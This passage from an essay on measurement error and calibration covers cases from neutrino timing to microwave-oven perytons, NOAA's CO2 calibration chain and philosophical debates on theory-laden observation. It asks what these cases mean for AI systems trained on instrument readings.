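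The paper also contained a clue. If the ocean had cooled, the water should have contracted and slowed sea level rise. Sea level kept rising, and the authors inferred that land ice must be melting faster. This seemed plausible because it fitted new estimates from Greenland and Antarctica.

The paper came out in September 2006, and by the following April the team had identified both faults. In August, Willis, Lyman and colleagues (2007) attributed about half of the false cooling to each fault in *Correction to "Recent cooling of the upper ocean"*. They wrote that the original paper had estimated sampling errors carefully but had not looked for biases between types of instrument, and that both biases were substantially larger than the sampling errors. Slides from around that time, Johnson, Lyman and Willis's *Global Interannual Upper Ocean Heat Content (& Sea-Surface Salinity) Variability*,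 list both faults and add that the team was "still estimating sampling errors only". The team did not yet have a way to include the biases in the error bar.

A system trained on these profiles would have concluded that the ocean was losing heat at about one watt per square metre of the Earth's surface. If its developers had recorded the instrument type for each profile, it could have found the offset between probes and floats, but not which of them was right.

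### The ozone hole and the software that supposedly deleted it

Richard McPeters, who led NASA's ozone processing team, calls a popular story about the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole a myth. In the story, a NASA satellite recorded the ozone loss for years, but its software discarded the low values as impossible, and British scientists then discovered the hole with an old instrument on the ground. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim kept hearing this from colleagues, none of whom could supply any facts, so he wrote to NASA. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) prints McPeters's reply, which traces the story to a colleague's wrong answer on a television programme.

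NASA's software flagged low ozone values as doubtful but kept them. An instrument on the Nimbus-7 satellite measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back from the atmosphere, and the software converted these readings into amounts of ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of ozone overhead. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the software could not reliably process readings far outside this range. It therefore flagged totals below 180 units, which nobody had reliably measured before 1983.

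In the summer of 1984 the team, which was running about nine months behind, processed the readings from October 1983 and saw a sudden jump in the number of flagged readings. They had reason to suspect the satellite, because it was well past its design life of one year and contamination had already damaged its optics. So they compared its readings with those from the only ground station whose data they had, at the South Pole. The station's readings were about 300 units where the satellite's were less than 180.

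The station's readings were wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, and scientists later withdrew them. The NASA team kept checking, and in October 1984 it received new data from the South Pole that supported the satellite's measurements. In December the team submitted a summary of the finding to a conference to be held the next August.

The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone at its Halley Bay station with a Dobson spectrophotometer, which measures how much ultraviolet light reaches the ground. According to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, one of Jonathan Shanklin's main tasks after joining the Survey was to check and correct those readings. On 10 October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia, reported values of around 200 units and asked whether satellites could confirm them. The centre worked with balloons and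 rockets, and the letter led nowhere. Shanklin, Joseph Farman and Brian Gardiner published their finding in *Nature* in May 1985. A single value near 200 would have been weak evidence, since satellites had occasionally recorded such values over Antarctica since 1970. The long record of October readings at the same station persuaded people because it showed ozone falling from year to year.

The participants disagree about how attentive NASA was. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), Farman recalled that the software was flagging about 70% of the October data "but no-one was looking at it". Bhartia and McPeters say the team noticed the problem within hours. Their conference summary, submitted five months before the British paper appeared, supports them. But the popular story has some basis. In *Discovering the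 ozone hole*, Kleespies recalls plotting in 1978 where the ozone calculation failed and finding that the values below the lower limit were mostly over the Antarctic. Senior scientists debated the plot for most of an hour and left the question open. Schmidt concludes that the delay came from scattered groups not sharing their data, which seems right to me for 1984 but explains less about 1978.

A system trained on this data would have reached different conclusions depending on how its developers handled the flagged readings. Many developers would have dropped those readings as poor data, and their system, trained on no ozone values below 180 units, would have predicted an ordinary Antarctic spring. If developers had kept the readings, their system would have registered a drastic change over Antarctica in October 1983. Of the five cases, this one gives the most support to learning from raw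 readings, because the satellite was right and people's expectations slowed them down. But if the developers had used the South Pole station as the source of correct answers, they would have trained the system to output 300 units.

### Radio bursts from the kitchen

The Parkes radio telescope in Australia had no fault in the last case. From 1998 it recorded occasional bursts of radio waves lasting about a quarter of a second, which astronomers named *perytons*. The high frequencies in each burst arrived before the low ones, as they do when a distant signal passes through the thin gas between the stars. Astronomers use the size of this delay, the *dispersion measure*, to estimate how much gas a signal has crossed.

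Few astronomers believed that perytons came from space. The telescope's receiver has 13 beams that point at slightly different patches of sky, and perytons appeared in all of them at once, which suggests a source nearby. They also tended to appear during office hours. But perytons cast doubt on another signal. In 2007 astronomers had reported finding the first *fast radio burst*, a brief flash that seemed to come from far outside our galaxy, in Parkes data from 2001. Its dispersion measure was 375, and those of many perytons clustered around 400, so the burst might also have come from a source on the ground.

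Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*, found the source using a radio monitor that the observatory had installed in December 2014 to watch for interference. The telescope picked up three perytons in one week of January 2015, and each time the monitor recorded emission between 2.3 and 2.5 GHz, which is well above the band the telescope was observing but is where microwave ovens emit. An identical monitor 400 km away detected emission at the time of only one of the three, probably by coincidence, so the source had to be local.

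The team then tried to make a peryton. In February they heated mugs of water in the site's ovens and got one burst, apparently from an oven that somebody else was using. In March they pointed the telescope in directions where perytons were common, ran the ovens again and got none. On 17 March they opened the oven doors while the ovens were running instead of waiting for the timer. The oven in the staff kitchen produced three perytons at the exact moments when the door opened, with dispersion measures of 410, 410 and 400. An oven in the visitors' centre produced six more, at around 200, which matched a smaller group in the archive. Opening the door of a running oven produced a peryton about half the time.

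The team measured the dispersion of the three January perytons to within half a percent, but it had nothing to do with gas between the stars. They could not explain why an oven produces a sweep in frequency, or reproduce a series of 16 perytons that the telescope recorded in seven minutes in June 1998. But they could rule out the ovens as the source of the 2001 burst, because it appeared in only some of the beams, it came at 5:50 in the morning when the visitors' centre was closed, and the telescope's dish blocked the line of sight from the staff kitchen.

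A system trained on a single beam would have concluded that perytons and fast radio bursts were the same kind of signal. With data from all 13 beams and the time of each signal, it could probably have separated them, and might have noticed that perytons clustered around lunchtime. It could not have learned that perytons came from people opening the door of a running microwave oven, because the telescope's data contain no record of microwave use.

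### How often do error bars miss?

Five memorable failures are weak evidence of how common such failures are. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff looked for better evidence in past measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. They counted how often a newer, more precise value lay more than 2.3 of the older result's standard deviations away from it, and called this share the *surprise index*. If the old error bars had been accurate and the errors had followed a bell curve, the index would have been about 2%. The actual index was much higher, and Henrion and Fischhoff concluded that physicists consistently underestimated their errors.

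A respected figure can be wrong by much more than its stated margin of error. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed measurements of the speed of light and recommended 299,776 km per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, so his figure was off by about four times its stated margin.

Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, points to a likely cause. Laboratories often estimate their error from a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions, and the better the control, the more consistently each observation repeats any fault in the set-up. *Not Normal* (2016), a study of scientific uncertainties, distinguishes this statistical uncertainty from uncertainty due to calibration, gaps in knowledge of the instrument, and the theory used to interpret it. Some of these estimates rest on judgement, and people judge uncertainty badly. When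 psychologists ask experts and lay people for a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the value falls outside it in 20 to 45% of cases.

Overlooked instrument faults affect any system that learns from many laboratories at once. The standard way to combine results is to give more weight to those with smaller error bars. A laboratory that overlooks a fault reports error bars that are too small, so its results get too much weight.

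### What the cases have in common

In all five cases, the information that exposed the fault lay outside the readings that contained it:

| Case | When the fault was in the data | What the readings left out |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrinos | August 2008 to December 2011 | The delay in the fibre, which LVD's muons also revealed |
| Satellite temperatures | From 1978, with corrections in 1998 and 2005 | The satellites' height and the local time |
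| Ocean heat | 2003 to 2005, with a correction in 2007 | How the types of instrument compared |
| Ozone | October to December 1983 | The wavelengths used at the South Pole |
| Perytons | 1998 to 2015 | The state of an oven door |

Most of this information was easy to get once someone knew where to look, which was the hard part. It took a second look at a cable, a comparison of two archives or a mug of water.

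The cases differ more in how people found the fault. The satellite error came to light when a rival group processed the same readings differently. OPERA's own team found the neutrino fault by measuring the fibre again. In the ozone case, following the usual advice to check one instrument against another delayed a correct result for months, because the second instrument was faulty. How to use second instruments well is discussed later, with the checks that automated science would need.

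The cases are also a biased sample, because these faults produced results surprising enough to investigate. Neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light contradicted a century of physics, and measurements showing cooling air over a warming surface contradicted the models, so people looked for a mistake. A wrong reading that looks normal doesn't prompt that search. In 1984 the NASA team spent months questioning satellite readings that were right, but had no reason to question a South Pole station that wrongly reported 300 units, because everyone expected 300.

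## What makes a calibrated reading trustworthy?

Scientists believed the South Pole station's 300 units partly because the figure looked normal. A better reason to believe a reading is a record connecting the instrument to inputs of known value. Metrologists, who study measurement, call this *traceability*. JCGM's *metrological traceability*, an entry in the field's international vocabulary, defines it as a property of a measurement result, which must be linked to a reference by a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which adds uncertainty.

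Traceability in this sense is a property of a result, not of an instrument. A thermometer with a calibration certificate doesn't give traceable results if its user can't show that the certificate still applies. NIST holds other organisations responsible for establishing the traceability of their own results. The record also has to include the date when a laboratory used the reference, since references can change.

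Each link in the chain is a calibration, which has two steps in the vocabulary's definition, as quoted by IAS (2022), a laboratory accreditation body. First, the user measures known standards and works out how the instrument's readings relate to the standards' values, including the uncertainties in both. Then the user applies that relation in reverse to convert a new reading into a value. The cook did the first step with the reference weights and does the second by subtracting 20 g from the next reading.

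### From a glass vessel to Mauna Loa

Measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide have a long, well-documented calibration chain. An AI might one day depend on it, since Silver and Sutton suggest CO2 levels as one of their grounded rewards. These levels are expressed in parts per million (ppm), the number of CO2 molecules in every million molecules of dry air. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) maintains the reference scale for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). Hall, Crotwell and colleagues (2021) explain how it does this in *Revision of the World Meteorological Organization Global Atmosphere Watch (WMO/GAW) CO2 calibration*.

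At the top of the chain is a *manometer*, which here consists of two glass vessels in a temperature-controlled oven, one of about 6 litres and one of about 7 millilitres. An operator fills the large vessel with air and records its pressure and temperature. A pump then draws the air through traps cooled with liquid nitrogen, where the CO2 freezes. The operator removes the water, moves the CO2 to the small vessel, lets it warm up and records the pressure and temperature again. The amount of gas in a vessel is proportional to its pressure P times its volume V divided by its temperature T. Apart from small corrections, then,

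CO2 fraction = (P × V / T in the small vessel) ÷ (P × V / T in the large vessel)

The small vessel is about 860 times smaller than the large one, so the CO2 from air at 400 ppm fills it to about a third of the large vessel's original pressure, which a good gauge can measure accurately. This method doesn't need a sample whose CO2 content is already known, but it does need the ratio of the two volumes, which NOAA measures by letting gas expand from one vessel into the other. It also needs thermometers and a pressure gauge, which NOAA sends to accredited laboratories for calibration against national standards.

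The manometer is slow, so NOAA uses it only on a small set of air cylinders, the *primary standards*. For many years there were 15, with CO2 concentrations from 250 to 520 ppm, and NOAA measured each one every two or three years. It compares *secondary standards* with the primary standards, and *tertiary standards* with the secondary standards. NOAA uses the tertiary standards at its own observatories and supplies them to other laboratories. The CO2 concentration in a cylinder can drift as the cylinder empties, so NOAA uses the primary standards sparingly to make them last for decades.

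*How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) describes the last link in the calibration chain, the analyser at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. A laser shines into a chamber between highly reflective mirrors, then switches off, and a detector times how fast the light fades. CO2 absorbs the light, so more CO2 makes it fade faster. But the fading depends on the total amount of CO2 in the chamber, not on its share of the air, so the observatory needs gases with known CO2 levels to interpret it. About every two weeks, the analyser measures air from five standard cylinders, and software fits a curve that relates the readings to the known values.

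Once an hour, the analyser also measures a reference cylinder. The software uses the difference between this reading and the outside-air reading, so short-term drift in the analyser cancels out. As a test, every 11 hours the analyser measures a cylinder whose CO2 content NOAA knows but the software treats as unknown. If the calculated value is wrong, the calibration has a fault. Because the interval is 11 hours rather than 12, the test falls at different times of day and can reveal faults that occur only at certain hours.

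### How uncertainties combine

The squares of independent errors add up, as b² and σ²/n did for a single biased instrument. The typical total error of a chain is therefore the square root of the sum of its links' squared uncertainties.

Hall and colleagues put the manometer's uncertainty at 400 ppm at 0.17 ppm. This covers two standard deviations, so one is about 0.085. Passing the value down to a tertiary cylinder added about 0.03 ppm with the infrared analysers that NOAA used until 2016. Suppose the instrument in the field adds another 0.05:

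| Link | Standard uncertainty (ppm) | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Manometer | 0.085 | 0.0072 |
| Transfer to a tertiary cylinder | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| Field instrument (assumed) | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Whole chain | 0.103 | 0.0106 |

The three uncertainties combine to 0.103 ppm, less than their sum of 0.165 ppm. The largest one accounts for most of the total, so reducing the others lowers it only slightly. The laser system that replaced the infrared analysers cut the transfer uncertainty to 0.01 ppm, but here that would lower the total only to 0.099 ppm.

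The rule requires independent errors, but two observatories that get their cylinders from NOAA share the manometer's error. If the manometer reads 0.1 ppm low, both observatories will too. This helps when scientists compare the two, because the shared error cancels. Leaving out the field instruments, the uncertainty of the difference is √(0.03² + 0.03²), or about 0.04 ppm. Treating the two chains as independent would give about 0.13 ppm. The WMO wants stations in the Northern Hemisphere to agree to within 0.1 ppm, because small differences between places show where CO2 enters and leaves the air. A common standard makes that feasible. However, averaging results from a thousand observatories that use the standard would not reduce the manometer's 0.085 ppm uncertainty.

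### When the top of the chain was wrong

In 2021, Hall and colleagues reported that the manometer had been reading low. They replaced the X2007 scale with X2019, which is 0.18 ppm higher at 400 ppm.

They had found two faults. Real gases depart slightly from the simple law above, and the software had used the correction for CO2 at 320 kelvin instead of 310. This mistake lowered the results by about 0.03 ppm. The larger fault was probably in the rubber seals of the small vessel, which seem to absorb CO2. The software recorded the highest value it calculated as the gas warmed, but by then some of the gas had already gone. In one typical run, the loss was about 0.14 ppm.

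Repeating the measurements had not exposed either fault. NOAA had based X2007 on seven rounds of measurement between 1996 and 2006, and the results of three later rounds were close enough that NOAA kept the existing values. An earlier analysis had put the standard uncertainty at 0.069 ppm. The correction was about two and a half times that, large enough that Henrion and Fischhoff would have counted it as a surprise.

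A different method supports the new scale, X2019. NOAA weighed pure CO2 into cylinders and diluted it with weighed amounts of CO2-free air, which avoids the small vessel and its seals. These cylinders agreed with X2019 to within 0.03 ppm on average. NIST's own weighed standards had differed from the old scale by 0.19 ppm, and after the revision the average difference was zero, give or take 0.03 ppm. Some of NOAA's experiments suggested that the seals absorb gas faster at first than the correction assumes, which would leave X2019 about 0.2 ppm too low, but the weighed cylinders show no sign of such an error.

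The checks at Mauna Loa could not have revealed the fault. Staff there also collect air in glass flasks and send them to NOAA's laboratory in Colorado, whose results differ from the analyser's by about 0.1 ppm on average. Tans and Thoning value this comparison because calibration is "necessary, but not sufficient". Air can change in the pipes or the dryer, and calibration doesn't cover this. But the laboratory measures the flasks on the same CO2 scale, so an error in the scale affects both results equally.

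A change of 0.18 ppm is only about a month's growth in atmospheric CO2, but if some stations change scale and others do not, the false difference between them could look like a source of CO2 or a forest absorbing it. If an agent's reward depended on slowing the yearly rise of about 2 ppm, switching scales partway through would add 9% to one year's measured rise, and the agent would lose reward for a change it did not cause.

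NOAA could not correct the old data just by adding 0.18 ppm, because the correction varies with the amount of CO2 and is little more than half as large at 300 ppm. Some individual cylinders also had errors. NOAA's database listed one primary standard as 389.55 ppm instead of 389.64. A secondary standard in use in 2008 drifted upwards by about 0.2 ppm over two years, but NOAA had treated it as constant. Cylinders calibrated against it received values that were too low, and this shifted the records at NOAA's observatories. Converting those records with a single formula would leave errors of up to 0.09 ppm in some years.

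NOAA therefore advises laboratories to recalculate their records from raw data, using the new values for each cylinder, and not to mix the two scales. Mauna Loa can do this because it keeps the analyser's original output. *Revision of 22-year Records of Atmospheric Baseline CO2 in South Korea* (2021) describes a similar recalculation at Korean stations. Older data are harder to convert because, until 2000, NOAA's scale mixed its own measurements with values from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, which had previously maintained the world scale. NOAA did not document the mixture well, so Hall and colleagues could not establish exactly how some older records relate to the new scale.

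### How did anyone check the first thermometer?

The CO2 scale depends on thermometers, and those depend on better thermometers, in a chain that goes back to a time when nobody had a reliable one. A mercury thermometer gives the right temperature only if mercury expands by equal amounts for equal steps in temperature. To test that, you would need to know the true temperature at each step, which requires a thermometer you already trust. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

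It was a practical problem as well, because thermometers with different liquids disagreed. Lecture notes from NYU reproduce this comparison from Chang's book, in degrees Celsius:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers marked them that way. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which was right between those points by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. The mercury thermometer came closest to the calculated values. But his calculation assumed that heating water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. His critics denied this, and he could not test it without a thermometer already known to be accurate.

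Chang answers that people could start with a poor thermometer and improve it. He calls this *epistemic iteration*, a process of "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one". People first noticed that fluids expand as they become hotter to the touch. They then built *thermoscopes*, which show whether one thing is hotter than another but give no numbers. People accepted thermoscopes because they agreed well enough with touch, and then used them to correct it. For example, a cave feels cooler in summer than in winter, but a thermoscope shows that it is warmer.

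The next stage was to find *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling was a poor candidate at first, because water can heat well past its usual boiling point before it bubbles. According to NYU's notes, ordinary water containing dissolved air, in a slightly rough or dirty vessel, largely avoids this problem. Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. With two fixed points, a maker could mark 0 and 100 on the tube and divide the space between them. This gave a numerical scale but did not remove the disagreement shown in the table.

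In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers without knowing the true temperature by checking whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) reports that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C. A single situation cannot have two temperatures, so at least some of the mercury thermometers had to be wrong. The air thermometers could still all have been wrong in the same way. According to NYU's notes, Regnault did not show that air expands evenly with temperature, and he tested only up to about 340 °C. William Thomson, who became Lord Kelvin, later defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, and his experiments with James Joule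 allowed physicists to calculate how far real gases departed from that definition.

Philosopher Eran Tal's *Calibration* (2017) treats calibration as modelling the measurement process. It starts from a distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* between a reading, which describes the instrument, and a measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object. Deriving an outcome from readings requires a model of the instrument, the object and their surroundings, so the same readings can support different outcomes. For example, a new model that included the seals gave a higher CO2 value from the same NOAA pressure readings. On this view, the test of accuracy is whether models of different measuring processes lead to consistent values.

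### Is agreement enough?

Critics can reply that instruments that agree can all be wrong if they share a bias. The encyclopedia describes this as a problem for anyone who treats convergence as a sign of truth. Chang himself writes that scientific progress "cannot mean closer approach to the truth", because nobody can compare a measured temperature with temperature itself.

Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts that measurement and theory develop together but thinks Chang concedes too much. His main example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin derived it from the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, Robert Millikan from the electric charge on drops of oil, and others from the glow of hot objects and the blue of the sky. All of these methods assume that matter consists of particles, but none assumes how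 many there are, so their agreement was not guaranteed. Isaac adds that scientists cannot make repeated measurements agree to more decimal places just by redefining their terms. He concludes that successful measurement reveals stable features of the world, even if the theory used to describe them later turns out to be wrong.

Isaac's argument works best when the methods differ. The ten rounds of manometer readings agreed, but the seals absorbed some of the CO2 in every round, so the agreement was no evidence against such a loss. The corrected manometer results also agreed with the weighed cylinders, which was much better evidence for the new scale because the seals have no effect on a balance.

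Even weak methods can support each other by agreeing. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, but his conversion to Fahrenheit gave temperatures that were far too high. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang argues that each of their methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. That agreement was a good reason to doubt Wedgwood's temperatures, since there was no obvious reason for such different methods to be wrong by the same amount.

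So Chang and Tal answer the charge that calibration is merely circular. Regnault's test did not assume its result, and mercury thermometers failed it. But Chang, Tal and Isaac do not rule out an error that every available method shares. Comparing those methods with each other cannot rule it out, although a new method that works differently may reveal it.

### Calibrated values or raw readings?

An AI trained on calibrated values is also trained on the choices behind them. At Mauna Loa, these include the fitted curve, the gas corrections, the CO2 scale and the rules for which air counts. The observatory aims to measure *background air*, which nearby plants and people have not altered, so it flags hours when the readings fluctuate too much or when wind is likely to have carried air up the mountain from the vegetation below. In 2014, only 38% of hours had no flag. A model trained on those hours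 would learn a good deal about CO2 across the Northern Hemisphere but very little about how local vegetation affects it on Mauna Loa in the afternoon.

These choices are mostly good and make results from different instruments comparable, but problems arise when one turns out to be wrong. NOAA could recalculate its records because it knew which cylinder was used to calibrate each value. If a model has learned from X2007 data, its developers must retrain it or correct its predictions, and they can do that only if they know which scale each training value used. If they combined files from before and after the change, the model might learn a jump of 0.18 ppm that never happened in the air.

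Training on raw readings avoids some of these choices, but a model given only the raw air measurements could not reliably tell a change of analyser, or drift within one, from a change in the air. In April 2019, for example, the observatory replaced an analyser that measured how much infrared light CO2 absorbs with the one that times how fast laser light fades, so the raw readings before and after that date come from different physical effects.

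The model could learn to make this distinction if its developers also gave it the readings from the standard cylinders and the cylinders' known values. It might learn a better relation than the fitted curve, for example by using the analyser's recorded temperature and flow rate. But developers could easily discard the cylinder readings by accident. The observatory flags calibration hours, like hours lost to faults such as broken pumps, as having no valid air measurement. The flagged hours made up about 10% of 2014, and someone cleaning the data would naturally delete them.

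Even a model given the cylinder readings would have learned the manometer's error, because the cylinders' values came from the manometer. To find that error, an AI would need results from an independent method, such as NOAA's weighed cylinders. An autonomous laboratory could prepare such cylinders itself, but it would then have to calibrate its balance.

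## Can instrument readings be free of theory?

NOAA needed theory to turn its manometer's pressure readings into a CO2 value. An advocate of learning from instruments could reply that the pressure readings themselves did not depend on theory. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether any part of an experiment is free of theory. *Theory-ladenness* is their term for the dependence of observations on the theories that people use to make, select or describe them. The dispute matters for AI because a system that learns from theory-laden readings could pick up human mistakes without reading any human text.

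### What does an experiment test?

In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the French physicist Pierre Duhem imagines a visit to a laboratory. A physicist is watching a band of light move along a scale as an iron bar carrying a mirror swings back and forth. If you ask what he is doing, he will say he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil, without mentioning the bar or the light.

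A physicist who infers an electrical resistance from the movement of a spot of light relies on theories of electricity, magnetism and optics, so if his result contradicts a prediction, any of those theories could be at fault. Suppose a hypothesis and a set of assumptions about the instruments together imply a certain reading. If that reading does not appear, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but logic alone doesn't settle which. Duhem's example was Newton's theory that light consists of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault showed that it travels more slowly. Duhem held that this refuted only the combination of the particle theory and the other assumptions behind the prediction, and that a determined physicist could have kept the particles and changed one of those assumptions.

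In 2011, the OPERA team measured neutrinos that appeared to arrive earlier than light would have. Relativity, combined with the team's assumptions about distances, clocks and cables, implied that this could not happen. Most physicists blamed the assumptions, and they were right. Duhem thought that physicists settle such cases by "good sense", because logic doesn't determine which premise to reject.

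His argument is about what people may conclude from a reading, and it gives no reason to think the reading itself changes with the theory. A physicist who rejected Ohm's law would still see the light stop at the same mark.

### Seeing, describing and choosing

Norwood Russell Hanson, an American philosopher, went further in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho believes the Sun circles the Earth, while Kepler believes the Earth turns. The same light reaches their eyes, but Hanson argued that in an important sense they see different things, because Tycho sees the Sun rise and Kepler sees the horizon drop away from it.

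Thomas Kuhn added evidence from psychology in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman had shown people brief glimpses of playing cards, some with the wrong colours, such as a red six of spades. People usually mistook these for ordinary cards without hesitation, and noticed the oddity only when they had longer to look. Kuhn thought astronomers had done something similar with Uranus, which they had recorded as a star at least seventeen times before William Herschel noticed in 1781 that it was unusual. Herschel himself first announced it as a comet.

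In these examples, theory affects what a person perceives, but it can also affect how people describe something they all perceive alike. In *Against Method* (1975), Paul Feyerabend discusses a stone dropped from a tower, which lands at the foot. Opponents of Copernicus argued that the stone falls straight down, so the Earth cannot be moving, because a moving Earth would carry the tower away from the falling stone. Galileo replied that observers see only the stone's motion relative to the tower, so the fall looks the same if the Earth carries both sideways. By describing the fall as "straight down", the opponents had assumed that all real motion is visible.

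Finally, theory affects what people choose to record. Karl Popper used to begin a lecture by telling his students to observe carefully and write down what they observed. They asked him what he wanted them to observe, since the instruction made no sense without a question or an interest.

A camera has no expectations about playing cards, so the problem Hanson and Kuhn raised about perception hardly applies to it. Advocates of learning from instruments are right to that extent. But someone still has to choose where to point the camera, and the stone's fall needs a description before it can support or contradict Copernicus.

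### Four replies

Jerry Fodor defended the neutrality of perception in *Observation Reconsidered* (1984). In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing out and the other has them pointing in. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Fodor concluded that beliefs have little effect on perception, so scientists with rival theories can still share observations. Paul Churchland answered in 1988 that perception can change with training, since people who wear goggles that turn the world upside down adapt after days or weeks. He also argued that even fixed perception would not be neutral, because if everyone's visual system made the same built-in assumption, people would agree and could all be wrong.

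For instruments, I think Churchland's second point matters more than who was right about eyes. A mercury thermometer gives the same reading whatever its user believes, so it doesn't favor one user's beliefs over another's. But the reading still depends on the assumption that mercury expands evenly, which the maker built into the scale.

Ian Hacking, in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), argued that people learn to trust instruments more by doing things with them than by knowing their theory. Biologists who know little optics learn to use a microscope by injecting fluid into a cell and watching what happens. In one of his examples, technicians draw a grid with a letter in each square at ordinary size, shrink it photographically and make it in metal. Through the microscope, you see the letters they drew. Biologists placed blood platelets on such grids and found small dense bodies in the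 same places with an electron microscope and with a fluorescence microscope, which detects light given off by the sample. It would be a strange coincidence if two such different processes produced the same false pattern.

Hacking's argument favours AI systems that run experiments over those that learn from archives. It is weaker where nobody can intervene, as in most of astronomy. It also requires the person using the grid to know what the letters were.

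James Bogen and James Woodward, in *Saving the Phenomena* (1988), separated *data* from *phenomena*. Thermometer readings taken as lead melts are data. They scatter, and they depend on the thermometer, the purity of the sample and the care of the observer. The phenomenon is that lead melts at about 327 °C, which many different set-ups can establish. Theories of metals explain the melting point but don't predict individual readings. Researchers use controls, calibration and statistics to get from data to phenomenon, and they seldom need to explain why lead melts to do so.

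So high-level theories need not influence instrument readings, contrary to what some followers of Kuhn supposed. But Bogen and Woodward's account of inferring phenomena from data still depends on assumptions about error. A model trained only to predict the next thermometer reading learns about data in their sense, and would need a further step to infer the melting point of lead.

The last reply seems to me the most useful, and Duhem partly anticipated it. He noticed that a physiologist can use a thermometer, which relies on physics, without assuming anything about physiology. The theory behind an instrument need not be the theory under test. In *Science and Objectivity* (1989), Peter Kosso made this kind of independence a measure of how objective an observation is.

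In some of the earlier cases the instrument's theory was independent of the theory being tested, and in others it was not. The Halley Bay spectrophotometer relied on the way ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, and nothing in that theory implied that ozone over Antarctica would stay at 300 units, so the instrument could give a surprising reading. But the satellite temperatures that Mears and Wentz corrected with the help of a climate model were not independent in this way when scientists used them to test climate models. The reply fails completely when the instrument's own theory is in question, as in the circular problem of calibrating the first thermometers.

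### Weber's gravitational waves

Sometimes nobody knows what readings a working instrument should give. In the 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, hung up aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne and fitted them with crystals that turned vibrations into a voltage. General relativity predicts *gravitational waves*, ripples in space that stretch and squeeze whatever they cross, and Weber expected a strong one to make a bar ring. Heat in the metal also makes a bar vibrate, so he ran detectors in Maryland and near Chicago, about 1,000 km apart, and looked for simultaneous jumps. To estimate how many matches chance would produce, he shifted one record in time against the other and counted again. In 1969 he announced that he had found more matches than chance would explain.

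Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing, and by 1975 most physicists had stopped believing him. The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed many of those involved, asked how they knew that the other detectors were the good ones. In *Changing Order* (1985) he called this problem the *experimenters' regress*. You need a good detector to find out whether gravitational waves reach the Earth. You have to check whether a detector gives the right result to know that it is good. But whether the right result is a signal or no signal depends on whether the waves reach the Earth.

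Collins had earlier studied physicists who were building a new kind of laser, and they could tell whether it worked because a working laser could burn through concrete. With gravitational waves, he found physicists judging each other's experiments partly by the experimenter's reputation, personality, university and even nationality. Calibration didn't fully solve the problem. Weber's critics put electrical pulses of known energy into the bars, but Collins said this assumed that gravitational waves act on a bar as the pulses do. Weber's method of analysis detected the pulses less well than his critics' method, and he replied that real waves might have a different shape.

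Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that physicists had better reasons than these for rejecting Weber's results. Weber's critics had analysed their own data with both his method and theirs and found nothing. One of Weber's computer programs contained an error that created false matches. The most damaging problem was that he had reported an excess of simultaneous jumps between his detector and another group's without realising that the two records used different time zones. The jumps he had matched were more than four hours apart. No passing wave could have caused the matches, so his method could produce a signal where there was none.

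Franklin has the stronger argument, although Collins was right that no single test compelled anyone to agree. The time-zone mistake served as an accidental control that people could interpret without taking a position on whether gravitational waves exist.

Physicists eventually detected the waves in September 2015, when the two LIGO detectors in the United States, which time laser light along tunnels 4 km long, recorded a signal. Weber's bars were many thousands of times too insensitive to register such a signal. Software that looked for any brief disturbance matching in both detectors, without using the wave shapes predicted by relativity, flagged it within minutes. A second search using the predicted shapes then found it too. To estimate how often chance would produce a similar signal, the team shifted one detector's record in time relative to the other's, as Weber had done.

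### Where does theory enter a model trained on raw readings?

In *The End of Theory* (2008), Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, argued that large datasets had made this debate obsolete. He wrote that scientists had used models because they had no choice, but that companies like Google now "don't have to settle for models at all". The biology blog Denim and Tweed, in *Wired drinks the Science 2.0 kool-aid* (2008), quoted his line "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves" and asked whether anyone still read Popper.

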